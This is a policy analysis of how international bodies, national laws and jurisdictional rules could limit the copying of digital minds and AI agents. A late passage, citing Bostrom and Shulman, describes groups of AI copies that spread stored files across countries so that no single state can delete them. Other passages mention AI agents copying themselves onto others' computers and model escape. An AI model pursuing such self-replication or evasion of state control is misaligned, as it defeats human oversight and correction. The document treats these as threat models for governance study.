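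Someone who thinks each of these three probabilities is 50% must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident in each safeguard in turn, or almost certain of one of them. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, and argues only that it would be a serious mistake to rule out such a future. (The formula also ignores the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.)

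The minimum holds only if competition is bound to decide the outcome when all three safeguards are missing. If Saad is right that some limits cost almost nothing, countries might keep those limits without any of the three. That could work for a rule against certain mind-like features, but not for a cap on cheap digital labour, where the cost is unavoidable.

### What partial or temporary limits could achieve

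Saad thinks people dismiss prevention too quickly because they assume it requires a worldwide ban. In Meditations on Digital Minds, he argues that prevention "admits of partial achievement". Vaccines are worth having even when they don't wipe out a disease, and a local or temporary limit could likewise spare many minds from mistreatment.

The overtaking example gives a rough estimate of how much good a limit does when one country rejects it. If every country allowed copying, the world economy would have size 100 × 2^t after t years, compared with 2^t for the permissive country alone. If the number of digital minds is proportional to the size of the economy that runs them, the limit prevents 99% of the digital minds that would otherwise exist at any given date. But the permissive country grows 100-fold in 6.6 years, so the limit is also equivalent to a 6.6-year delay. Hanson's claim that a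 ban only delays the change is therefore consistent with Saad's claim that partial limits do good. If the population eventually reached a ceiling, the delay would avoid 6.6 years of whatever suffering the full population would have experienced.

A country's limits achieve less if developers move abroad. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance* (Meditations on Digital Minds), Saad warns that local prevention may only drive developers to other jurisdictions or encourage them to hide signs that a system is a digital mind. If enough developers moved to raise the permissive country's starting share of the world's copying capacity from 1% to 50%, the delay would fall from 6.6 years to one year.

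Delay can also do harm. Hanson argued that it would make the eventual change more sudden and unequal, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. If their prices halved every two years, investors could immediately buy about ten times as many copies when a 6.6-year ban ended as they could have bought for the same money when it began. The first few dozen people to become emulations could then fill almost every kind of job with their copies before anyone else could compete. A quota that rose each year would avoid some of this shock, because the number of copies would not jump from zero.

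Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad raised similar objections to a moratorium. A pause could rule out small early experiments that would help people learn to live with digital minds, and it could push research underground. Countries that stayed out might pressure the others to keep pace. The survey also records the view that preventing digital minds that could collectively do more harm than humanity would probably require strong coordination, which is unlikely to arrive in time.

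The value of a temporary limit depends on what people do before it ends. In Meditations on Digital Minds' *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad suggests ending prevention only when certain conditions hold. For example, researchers might need to be able to identify digital minds and their interests, or governments might need to build institutions that can protect them. These conditions are unlikely to be met in 6.6 years unless somebody starts work on them early.

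It is also unclear whether early rules will last. *Digital minds governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two possibilities. Larger historical forces may swamp the effects of early policies, in which case a country's limit might achieve only a delay. Or early policies may become hard to reverse, which would make a good limit more valuable and a badly designed one more dangerous.

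## Does any existing international body have the power to impose a limit?

Only the United Nations Security Council could bind every country to a limit on digital minds, and any of its five permanent members could veto one. Other bodies either advise governments or bind only the countries that have joined them.

| Body | Legal force of its rules | Countries covered | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
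| UN General Assembly | Recommendations | 193 | Diplomatic pressure |
| UN Security Council | Binding orders, once it finds a threat to peace | 193 | Sanctions or military force |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Binding treaty | Those that ratify it | Reports to the other parties |
| European Union | Binding laws, in areas its treaties cover | 27 | Courts and fines |
| OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) | Mostly recommendations, with a rarely used power to make binding decisions | 38 | Peer review |
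| UNESCO (the UN's culture and science agency) | Recommendations, and treaties for those that ratify them | More than 190 | Reports by governments |

### What the Security Council could order

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the UN Security Council can order member states to impose sanctions, but only after deciding that something threatens international peace. If sanctions would not be enough, it can authorise military force. Members' duty to obey these orders overrides their obligations under other treaties. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, with none of the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against.

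Most of these orders deal with one country or conflict, but the Council has occasionally made rules for the whole world. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make funding terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified at the time. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, and to control the materials used to make them.

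The Council could follow the same pattern for digital minds, ordering every state to ban unlicensed copying, punish offenders and report to a committee. Such a resolution could have the same weaknesses as the earlier two. Neither earlier resolution set automatic penalties for states that did too little, and many states still lack some of the controls that Resolution 1540 requires. Resolution 1373 also did not define terrorism, so each government used its own definition, and some used a very broad one against dissidents. If a resolution left "digital mind" undefined, governments could choose a definition so narrow that it covered nothing their companies made.

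The Council has also set numerical caps. In 2017 it limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year, and a panel of UN experts tracked the shipments and reported that the country was probably exceeding the limit. A quota on digital minds for 193 countries would be much harder to set and enforce, because running programs are harder to count than tankers and the countries would have to negotiate how to share out the total.

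The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 1992 it found that the scale of human suffering in Somalia was such a threat, and in 2014 it said the same of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. If one country seemed likely to outgrow and dominate the rest by copying digital workers, that would fairly easily count as a threat. The suffering of digital minds might count by analogy with Somalia, if governments believed that these minds could suffer. Falling wages would be the hardest to classify as a threat.

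Some governments object to this kind of lawmaking altogether. During the debate on Resolution 1540, India and Pakistan questioned whether fifteen states should legislate for everyone else, though Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution. The objection would be stronger against a rule that reached into ordinary commerce, and a state that thought the rule illegitimate might enforce it half-heartedly. But no court can routinely review the Council's decisions and strike them down, so the main practical restraint on its power is its own voting rule.

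### Why it does not use that power

The UN Security Council lacks the will to impose a limit. It also lacks the power to impose one on the United States or China against their wishes, because both have vetoes. Their consent matters most, because they lead the development of AI.

The Security Council has the power to impose a limit on any country that is not a permanent member or protected by one. If other countries needed to keep up a chip embargo against a country that allowed unlimited copying, the Council could make the embargo a legal duty for every UN member. Exporters would still be tempted to cheat, but their governments would be breaking the Charter if they allowed it.

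The voting rule makes agreement easier to reach than unanimity among all states. If each of the five permanent members independently has a 99% chance of accepting a limit, the chance that none of them objects is 95%, compared with 14% for all 193 UN members. But if each of the five is only 50% likely to go along, the chance falls to 3%. (Real governments influence each other, so these figures only show how strongly the result depends on a few countries.)

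The American position suggests that even 50% may be too high. At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over the technology. President Trump repeated the message to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that some elements of the technology were harmful and needed careful management. A worldwide cap on copying would be regulation of this kind.

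China's leaders speak more favourably of international rules. EconoTimes also reported that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards for AI. Supporting shared rules falls well short of accepting a cap. China would probably refuse a quota based on the number of chips each country has now, because it would preserve the American lead, and the United States would probably refuse one based on population, because it would favour China.

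Resolutions 1373 and 1540 passed because they restrained people whom no permanent member wanted to protect. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, which Resolution 1540 did not require them to give up. The Council might therefore agree to act against AI agents that copied themselves without permission, or against criminals who ran them, well before it agreed to limit what American and Chinese companies sell. Such a rule would cover the "free agents" in Shiller's forecast but not the copied contract lawyers, whose employers would have licences.

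A shock could change the politics quickly, as it did in 2001. But a permanent member would still have to consider that it might never be able to repeal a limit it had voted for. A resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any of the five can veto that. For example, the cap on oil shipments to North Korea has no end date, but the UN panel of experts that tracked the shipments needed a new mandate every year, and Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. The cap is still in force, but the panel is gone. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team.

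### Bodies that bind the countries that join

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, but the convention binds only parties that ratify it. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. China took no part in the drafting and has not signed.

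The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These obligations apply fully to public authorities, but each party may choose whether to apply them to private companies or deal with companies by other means. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore join and still let a military laboratory or a company's research division run a million copies of an AI system.

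One clause that comes closer to the subject requires each party to the treaty to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could cite this clause if it worried that someone might threaten democracy by copying digital minds to create a majority of voters. But the clause only requires the government to consider a ban, and the rights it protects are those of humans. The parties report to one another, and no court or regulator can penalise a party that ignores the treaty.

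The European Union has much stronger powers over its own members. In 2024 its Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every day that it failed to correct its asylum rules. When Hungary refused to pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. No other body in the table has such a routine way to collect a fine from a government that disobeys it.

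But the Union can legislate only in areas that its treaties assign to it, and one of the broadest of these is the smooth running of its single market. In 2000 the Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising, partly because it covered posters, parasols and ashtrays, and banning those did nothing to help trade between member states. But the Court later upheld a ban on the sale of most seal products. Some member states had passed their own bans because people objected to how hunters killed the seals, and a common rule removed the resulting differences between national markets. If several member states restricted the copying of digital minds for moral reasons and others did not, the Union could probably justify a common limit on similar grounds.

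The kind of limit would also affect how many governments had to agree. Most single-market laws need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, as well as a majority in the European Parliament. A licensing system for copying could probably pass this way. Taxes need every government's consent, so a single member state that wanted to keep its data centres could block Hanson's proposal to tax copies.

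The European Union can regulate some foreign companies by setting conditions on what they sell in Europe, as its AI Act does. It could forbid European firms to hire an unlicensed copy of a digital lawyer running in a foreign data centre, which would partly protect European lawyers' wages. But the copy could still exist and work for clients elsewhere.

### Bodies that can only advise

The General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI, none of which imposes legal duties on states. In March 2024 it adopted without a vote a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had proposed. The Assembly can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty, but each state decides whether to ratify it.

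In August 2025 the Assembly created two new bodies for AI. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons, and it has no power to make rules. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise research on the technology's benefits and risks. Its mandate calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could publish evidence about how fast digital minds were multiplying but not recommend a cap. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the votes against.

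The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, compares governments' statements there. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. Neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. Many participants called for some coordination of regulation, but they said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security.

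Access was the most common theme across these divisions. Governments that have few chips and no leading AI companies want a share of both, and according to EJIL: Talk!, access is the subject on which the Dialogue could actually produce commitments. The United Nations' proposed themes included helping developing countries with high-performance computing and developing open AI models. Both would make a limit on digital minds harder to agree on or enforce. If more countries had large data centres, a limit would need the consent of more governments, and anyone with enough hardware can copy an open model. Governments seeking access might still support a limit that gave them a fair share of the permitted copies, but they are unlikely to support one imposed before they had any copies.

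The Dialogue's two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij writes that the protection of children stood out among the summary's recurring themes. The next chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. De Mooij thinks that the UN's openness to every country gives the process legitimacy but also makes agreement on anything substantial harder. Countries can agree on child safety because no government opposes it, but a cap on the number of digital minds would be much harder to agree on if it cost some of them a great deal of money.

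The OECD and UNESCO also publish principles for AI. The OECD's principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, have influenced the wording of many laws, including the definition of an AI system in the Council of Europe's convention. The OECD's founding treaty allows binding decisions, but a member that abstains is not bound, and China is not a member. All 193 members of UNESCO supported its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. UNESCO asks them to report on their progress but does not penalize those that make none. The United States has since announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

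### What the United States and China have agreed

Any worldwide limit needs both American and Chinese consent, so talks between the two governments may matter more than anything the larger bodies do. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi's state visit to Washington days later produced agreements on regular talks and on a channel for reporting incidents.

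ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments, neither of which commits either country to restrict anything. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "in November 2026". Both said they would set up a communication channel for incidents.

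Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some idea of the plan, under which the two sides would share methods for testing AI systems and warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

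*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further. It suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. It gave the escape of a model as an example. A channel built on these lines could provide early warning of uncontrolled copying, such as an AI agent copying itself onto other people's computers, but a company that started a million copies in its own data centre would not have to report them.

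Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

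The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying that both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). Xiong's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, but the agreement is consistent with Xi's remark about human control.

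It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange that both governments promised for November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the leaders met, still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments were competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement may have been possible because a promise to keep a human in charge of major attacks takes away little of either country's economic or technical advantage. A limit on the number of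 AI agents would restrict what they are competing over.

### Whether any of these bodies has considered digital minds

None of these bodies has adopted a rule on how many digital minds may exist. The closest they have come is considering whether an AI system could be a legal person, able to own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, as a company can.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation advises governments against giving AI systems legal personality, and says that people or organisations should always be responsible for what these systems do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could be made to pay for damage they caused. The Commission did not propose this, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. UNESCO and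 the Parliament were mainly concerned with who should be accountable when a machine does harm.

If every country refused to grant digital minds legal personality, copies could not vote or claim a basic income, which would protect elections and the safety net. Wages would still be unprotected, since an owner can hire out a machine that has no legal standing. If the copies could suffer, the refusal might leave them worse off, because they could not take their owners to court over their treatment.

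Officials have shown little interest in that last possibility. Metzinger, who called for a moratorium in 2021, served on an expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines put artificial consciousness in a footnote, as something some people considered a long-term concern and many others thought unrealistic.

National governments, whose votes decide what the international bodies do, have also done little to prepare. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) gave 31 jurisdictions scores out of 100 for how ready they are for the possibility of AI systems that can feel pleasure or suffering, a narrower category than digital minds as defined here. Policy and professional readiness each count for 20% of the score, and institutions, research, public discussion and the capacity to adapt each count for 15%. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49,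 and no jurisdiction was rated above "partially prepared". Research was the strongest category everywhere, and professional readiness was the weakest.

The scores are rough. Rost used language models to help produce them, had experts review the results, and calls the index preliminary. The scores also don't measure willingness to impose a limit. A country with good research and a lively public debate could score well and still decide to allow as many digital minds as its power grid could support.

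Rost attributes the British lead partly to the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a permanent committee to examine how government policies affect creatures that can feel. The committee can act without proof of sentience. In principle, Parliament could extend its work to machines. The committee could then advise ministers about digital minds, but ministers could reject the advice, and the committee would have no authority over data centres in other countries.

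## What happens when each country makes its own rules?

No country is known to limit how many copies of a digital mind a firm may run. The closest laws and bills regulate other things, and any numerical measure they use is either the number of users or the amount of computing power used in training.

| Law or bill | Status | What it regulates | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee | Passed between 2022 and 2026 | Legal status of AI | Nothing |
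| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, applying in stages | AI sold or used in the European Union | Training operations and users |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | AI services offered to the public | Nothing |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, September 2026 | Capabilities and training of AI | Training operations |
| US Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Bill, March 2026 | New data centres | Nothing, but it would restrict hardware |

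### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho passed the first state law denying AI personhood in 2022. Under the text printed in *Idaho Legislation*, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates North Dakota's law to 2023 and Utah's to 2024. Utah's law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

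More may follow. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's bill would also stop an AI system from being a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*.

Idaho's law against granting AI personhood does not mention creating or copying AI. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists no penalty for breaking the law, and a private firm would struggle to break it. A company in Boise could start a million copies of an AI legally under this law, because starting them does not grant them personhood.

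A law that denies digital minds personhood could even make copies cheaper. In the earlier example, an emulated contract lawyer costs $4,000 a year to run and wants $1,000 more before she will accept another copy. If she is legally property, her owner can ignore the $1,000, and copying stays profitable until pay falls to $4,000 instead of $5,000. The number of lawyers, N, then grows 25-fold instead of 20-fold if pay varies as 1/N, and 625-fold instead of 400-fold if pay varies as 1/√N. Denying personhood would raise the final number by 25% in the first case and 56% in the second, assuming that a copy works as well under orders as she would by choice.

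Liability, by contrast, gives owners a reason to make fewer copies, because they must pay for the harm the copies do. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. If liability added $1,000 a year to the cost of each lawyer, it would cancel the saving exactly.

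A copy without personhood also cannot borrow money to copy itself, although a human investor could do so on its behalf. Companies may offer a way round this. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under American law someone could set up a company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw, leaving the software in control of a legal person. Other scholars dispute this. Ohio's bill would make such an arrangement harder by barring AIs from managing companies.

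The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question of AI personhood permanently. A legislature can still repeal them, but the copies could not go to court to ask for a repeal, and firms that had come to depend on owning the copies would probably lobby against one.

### What Europe and China regulate

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it and report serious incidents. Regulators can also consider a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 European businesses have registered to use it. The developer of a popular model may therefore have more duties, but the Act sets no limit on the number of users or copies.

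The Act is still changing. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement on amendments shortly before most of the Act's provisions were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's original proposal would have delayed the rules on high-risk uses and simplified others, but it did not address the number of copies.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must control what their systems produce, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In December 2025 regulators published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality, which would require an assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A firm that runs a million agents internally falls outside the 2023 rules because it doesn't offer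 them to the public.

### What the American bills would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to the sponsors' summary, it would permanently ban any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A good emulation of a human brain would match human performance almost by definition. If courts counted emulations as AI systems, the bill would forbid even a single one.

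The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would outlaw what the leading developers already make. It would ban possessing such systems as well as deploying them, so keeping a copy of one would be a crime.

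Other AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would face a temporary pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, developers would need a charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and win approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

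The sponsors' summary contains no cap on copies. If a developer trained a model with half the threshold computing power, and the model had none of the six traits, the developer could run ten million copies of it. A court might treat ten million cooperating copies as one system with superhuman abilities, but the bill would then be limiting what the group could do. Ten million copies that worked separately would still be legal.

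The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is closer to a limit on the number of digital minds, since copies need hardware. The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Existing centres could still run more copies each year as software became more efficient.

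Two smaller proposals mention copying directly. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund research into ways to prevent self-awareness and self-replication in AI systems. A Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki would require a report to Congress on self-replication and other risks. Both address AI systems that copy themselves, and neither would stop an owner from making copies.

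None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the superintelligence ban "long odds" in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. States have acted instead, although Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, notes that President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI and that governors accept that the federal government has more power over AI threats.

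### Which country governs a copy?

Suppose an American company develops a digital mind, stores the file in Ireland, runs a copy in Malaysia and hires it out to a client in Brazil. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. Many states also claim power over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. All four countries could therefore regulate this copy, and their rules might conflict.

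Enforcement is narrower, because a country's police cannot raid a data centre abroad without permission. In practice, much depends on which country can put pressure on the company. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not reach Ireland. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that a company controls, wherever it is stored. The same approach would work for the file of a digital mind, as long as the company had assets or business to lose in the United States.

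A file's location can be hard to identify. In a similar dispute, Google explained that its network automatically moved data between countries and could split a single file into pieces stored in several places. An engineer could easily avoid a rule that applied only to minds "located" in a country.

### Export, migration or trafficking

A computer normally moves a file by writing a new copy and deleting the old one. If a digital mind is property, sending it abroad is an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration created export controls on the files of the most powerful closed AI models, but the Trump administration abandoned them four months later. A bill from August 2026, listed in PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*, is meant to protect the owners of American models from theft by stopping foreign adversaries from extracting the models' key technical features.

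If the mind is a person, the same transfer looks like migration. Bostrom and Shulman think that "teleportation" between computers can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, and need not be wrong if the mind consents. The law would still have to decide what happens if the second step fails and the original keeps running, since two people would then have a claim to the same bank account.

Without consent, the transfer could be a serious crime. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. But the main trafficking treaty, a United Nations protocol from 2000, protects "persons", so a country with a law like Idaho's would have no reason to apply it to a stolen copy.

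### Where computing goes when one country forbids it

The file itself can be sent quickly. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a one-terabyte AI model takes about 13 minutes to send. An emulation that needed one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take about 22 hours. A firm would have to send the data shared by all copies only once to start any number of them at the other end. Moving the chips to run them takes much longer, but the firm can avoid this if it can rent chips that are already there.

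Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for payment, shows how fast an industry can relocate. China banned it in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of world mining fell from nearly half in April to about zero in July, while the American share doubled to 35% by late August. Total mining fell by about half, then recovered by the end of the year. By January 2022, about a fifth of it was secretly taking place in China again.

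AI data centres are harder to move than mining machines because they need better cooling, networks and power supplies, but local rules still affect where companies build them. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, and developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Capacity there rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 by 2024, including planned sites. Cheap land and power also attracted developers, so the pause explains only part of the growth.

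Companies move profits even more easily. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that multinationals shifted about 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. When Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, critics quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) predicted that companies would move offshore. This is only a forecast, but past profit shifting makes it believable.

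Tax law also offers a partial remedy. Under the 15% global minimum tax, which many countries began to apply in 2024, other governments can collect the difference when a tax haven charges less. Hanson's tax on copies could work the same way, letting any country where a firm does business collect what the host country does not. This would not require the haven's agreement, but it would require that of large countries, and in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules of the minimum tax.

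The data-centre moratorium bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without comparable protections, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. This would make relocation harder, but it would not affect chips that had already been exported.

### One firm in three countries

A hypothetical firm runs a million copies of one emulated lawyer, with 300,000 in country A, 500,000 in B and 200,000 in C. Then A bans digital minds. B, where the firm has its headquarters, treats them as property. C grants them rights, including the right not to be deleted and a wage of at least $10,000 a year on top of their running costs.

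| What the firm does | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a copy | Crime | Investment | Creation of a person |
| Deletes a copy | Obedience to the ban | Disposal of an asset | Killing |
| Sends a copy abroad | Removal of a banned item | Export | Migration, or kidnapping if the copy objects |

When A's ban takes effect, the firm rents hardware in B and moves its 300,000 copies there. The world still has a million copies, and businesses in A can hire them over the internet, so A forbids that too. If businesses in A provided all the work for the 300,000 copies, the firm must now find other clients or shut the copies down. A may therefore reduce the number of copies by controlling its market, although controlling its data centres only moved them.

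C's law adds $2 billion a year to the cost of the firm's 200,000 copies there. The firm cannot delete them or send them to B against their will. But it can start all its new copies in B, because C protects minds running in C and has no power over a file stored elsewhere. If the firm's branch in C went bankrupt, someone there would have to pay $4,000 per copy, or $800 million a year, just to keep the 200,000 running.

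Suppose one of the copies in B sends herself to a server in C. Under B's law she has stolen company property, but under C's she is a refugee. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so C would probably refuse to hand over anyone who had helped her, and B would refuse to hand over a manager who had taken copies out of C without their consent.

Courts have faced a conflict like this before. Charles Stewart bought James Somerset as a slave in Virginia and later brought him to England, where Somerset escaped. Stewart had him recaptured and put on a ship to Jamaica to be sold. In 1772 Lord Mansfield ruled that English law did not allow Stewart to remove him by force, and Somerset went free. The ruling did not free people enslaved in Virginia.

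If C let all its residents vote, the firm could also send 500,000 loyal copies there before an election. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that minds produced by illegal mass-copying might have to accept less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to remove the incentive to make them. C could apply that rule only if it could find out each arrival's origin, and the records would be in B.

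### Organisations that no single country can stop

Moving between countries could also protect an organisation made up of copies. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups of minds that share a goal and will sacrifice themselves for it. The threat of prison or deletion would not deter a copy that cared only about the goal, rather than its own freedom or survival, and knew that others would carry on. Such groups can spread across several countries, and so "may be robust to the local actions of any single state".

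If A seized every copy on its territory, the organisation could restart them elsewhere from a stored file. If it kept that file in ten countries, and each government independently had a 90% chance of finding and destroying the file on its territory, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 35%. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that governments may have to aim their penalties at the group's goals, or at whoever created it. They also argue that society will need to monitor privately owned computers, but each government could order this only within its own borders.

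These organisations do not exist yet, and Bostrom and Shulman say only that they "may" be robust. A stored file does nothing until someone runs it, and an organisation big enough to matter would need chips, electricity, money and customers. Most advanced AI chips are in a few countries, so the organisation might survive a raid by one small country but lose nearly everything if the United States closed its data centres to it.

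### When a large market's rules spread

A country can sometimes regulate the rest of the world by regulating what companies sell to its own customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. Companies want to sell in Europe, and when it costs too much to make a separate version for everyone else, they follow European rules everywhere. In 2022, for example, the European Union passed a law requiring new phones to use the USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023.

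Governments also copy each other's laws. Brazil based much of its 2018 data-protection law on the European one. The US state of Illinois modelled its new AI law on those of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). These states are all in one country, though, and none of them limits the number of AI systems.

Companies often make separate versions of a product for different places when doing so costs little. When another European law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, Apple allowed them in the European Union and kept its old rules in most other places. The Union's top court ruled in 2019 that Google did not have to remove links from its search results worldwide to respect a European's "right to be forgotten".

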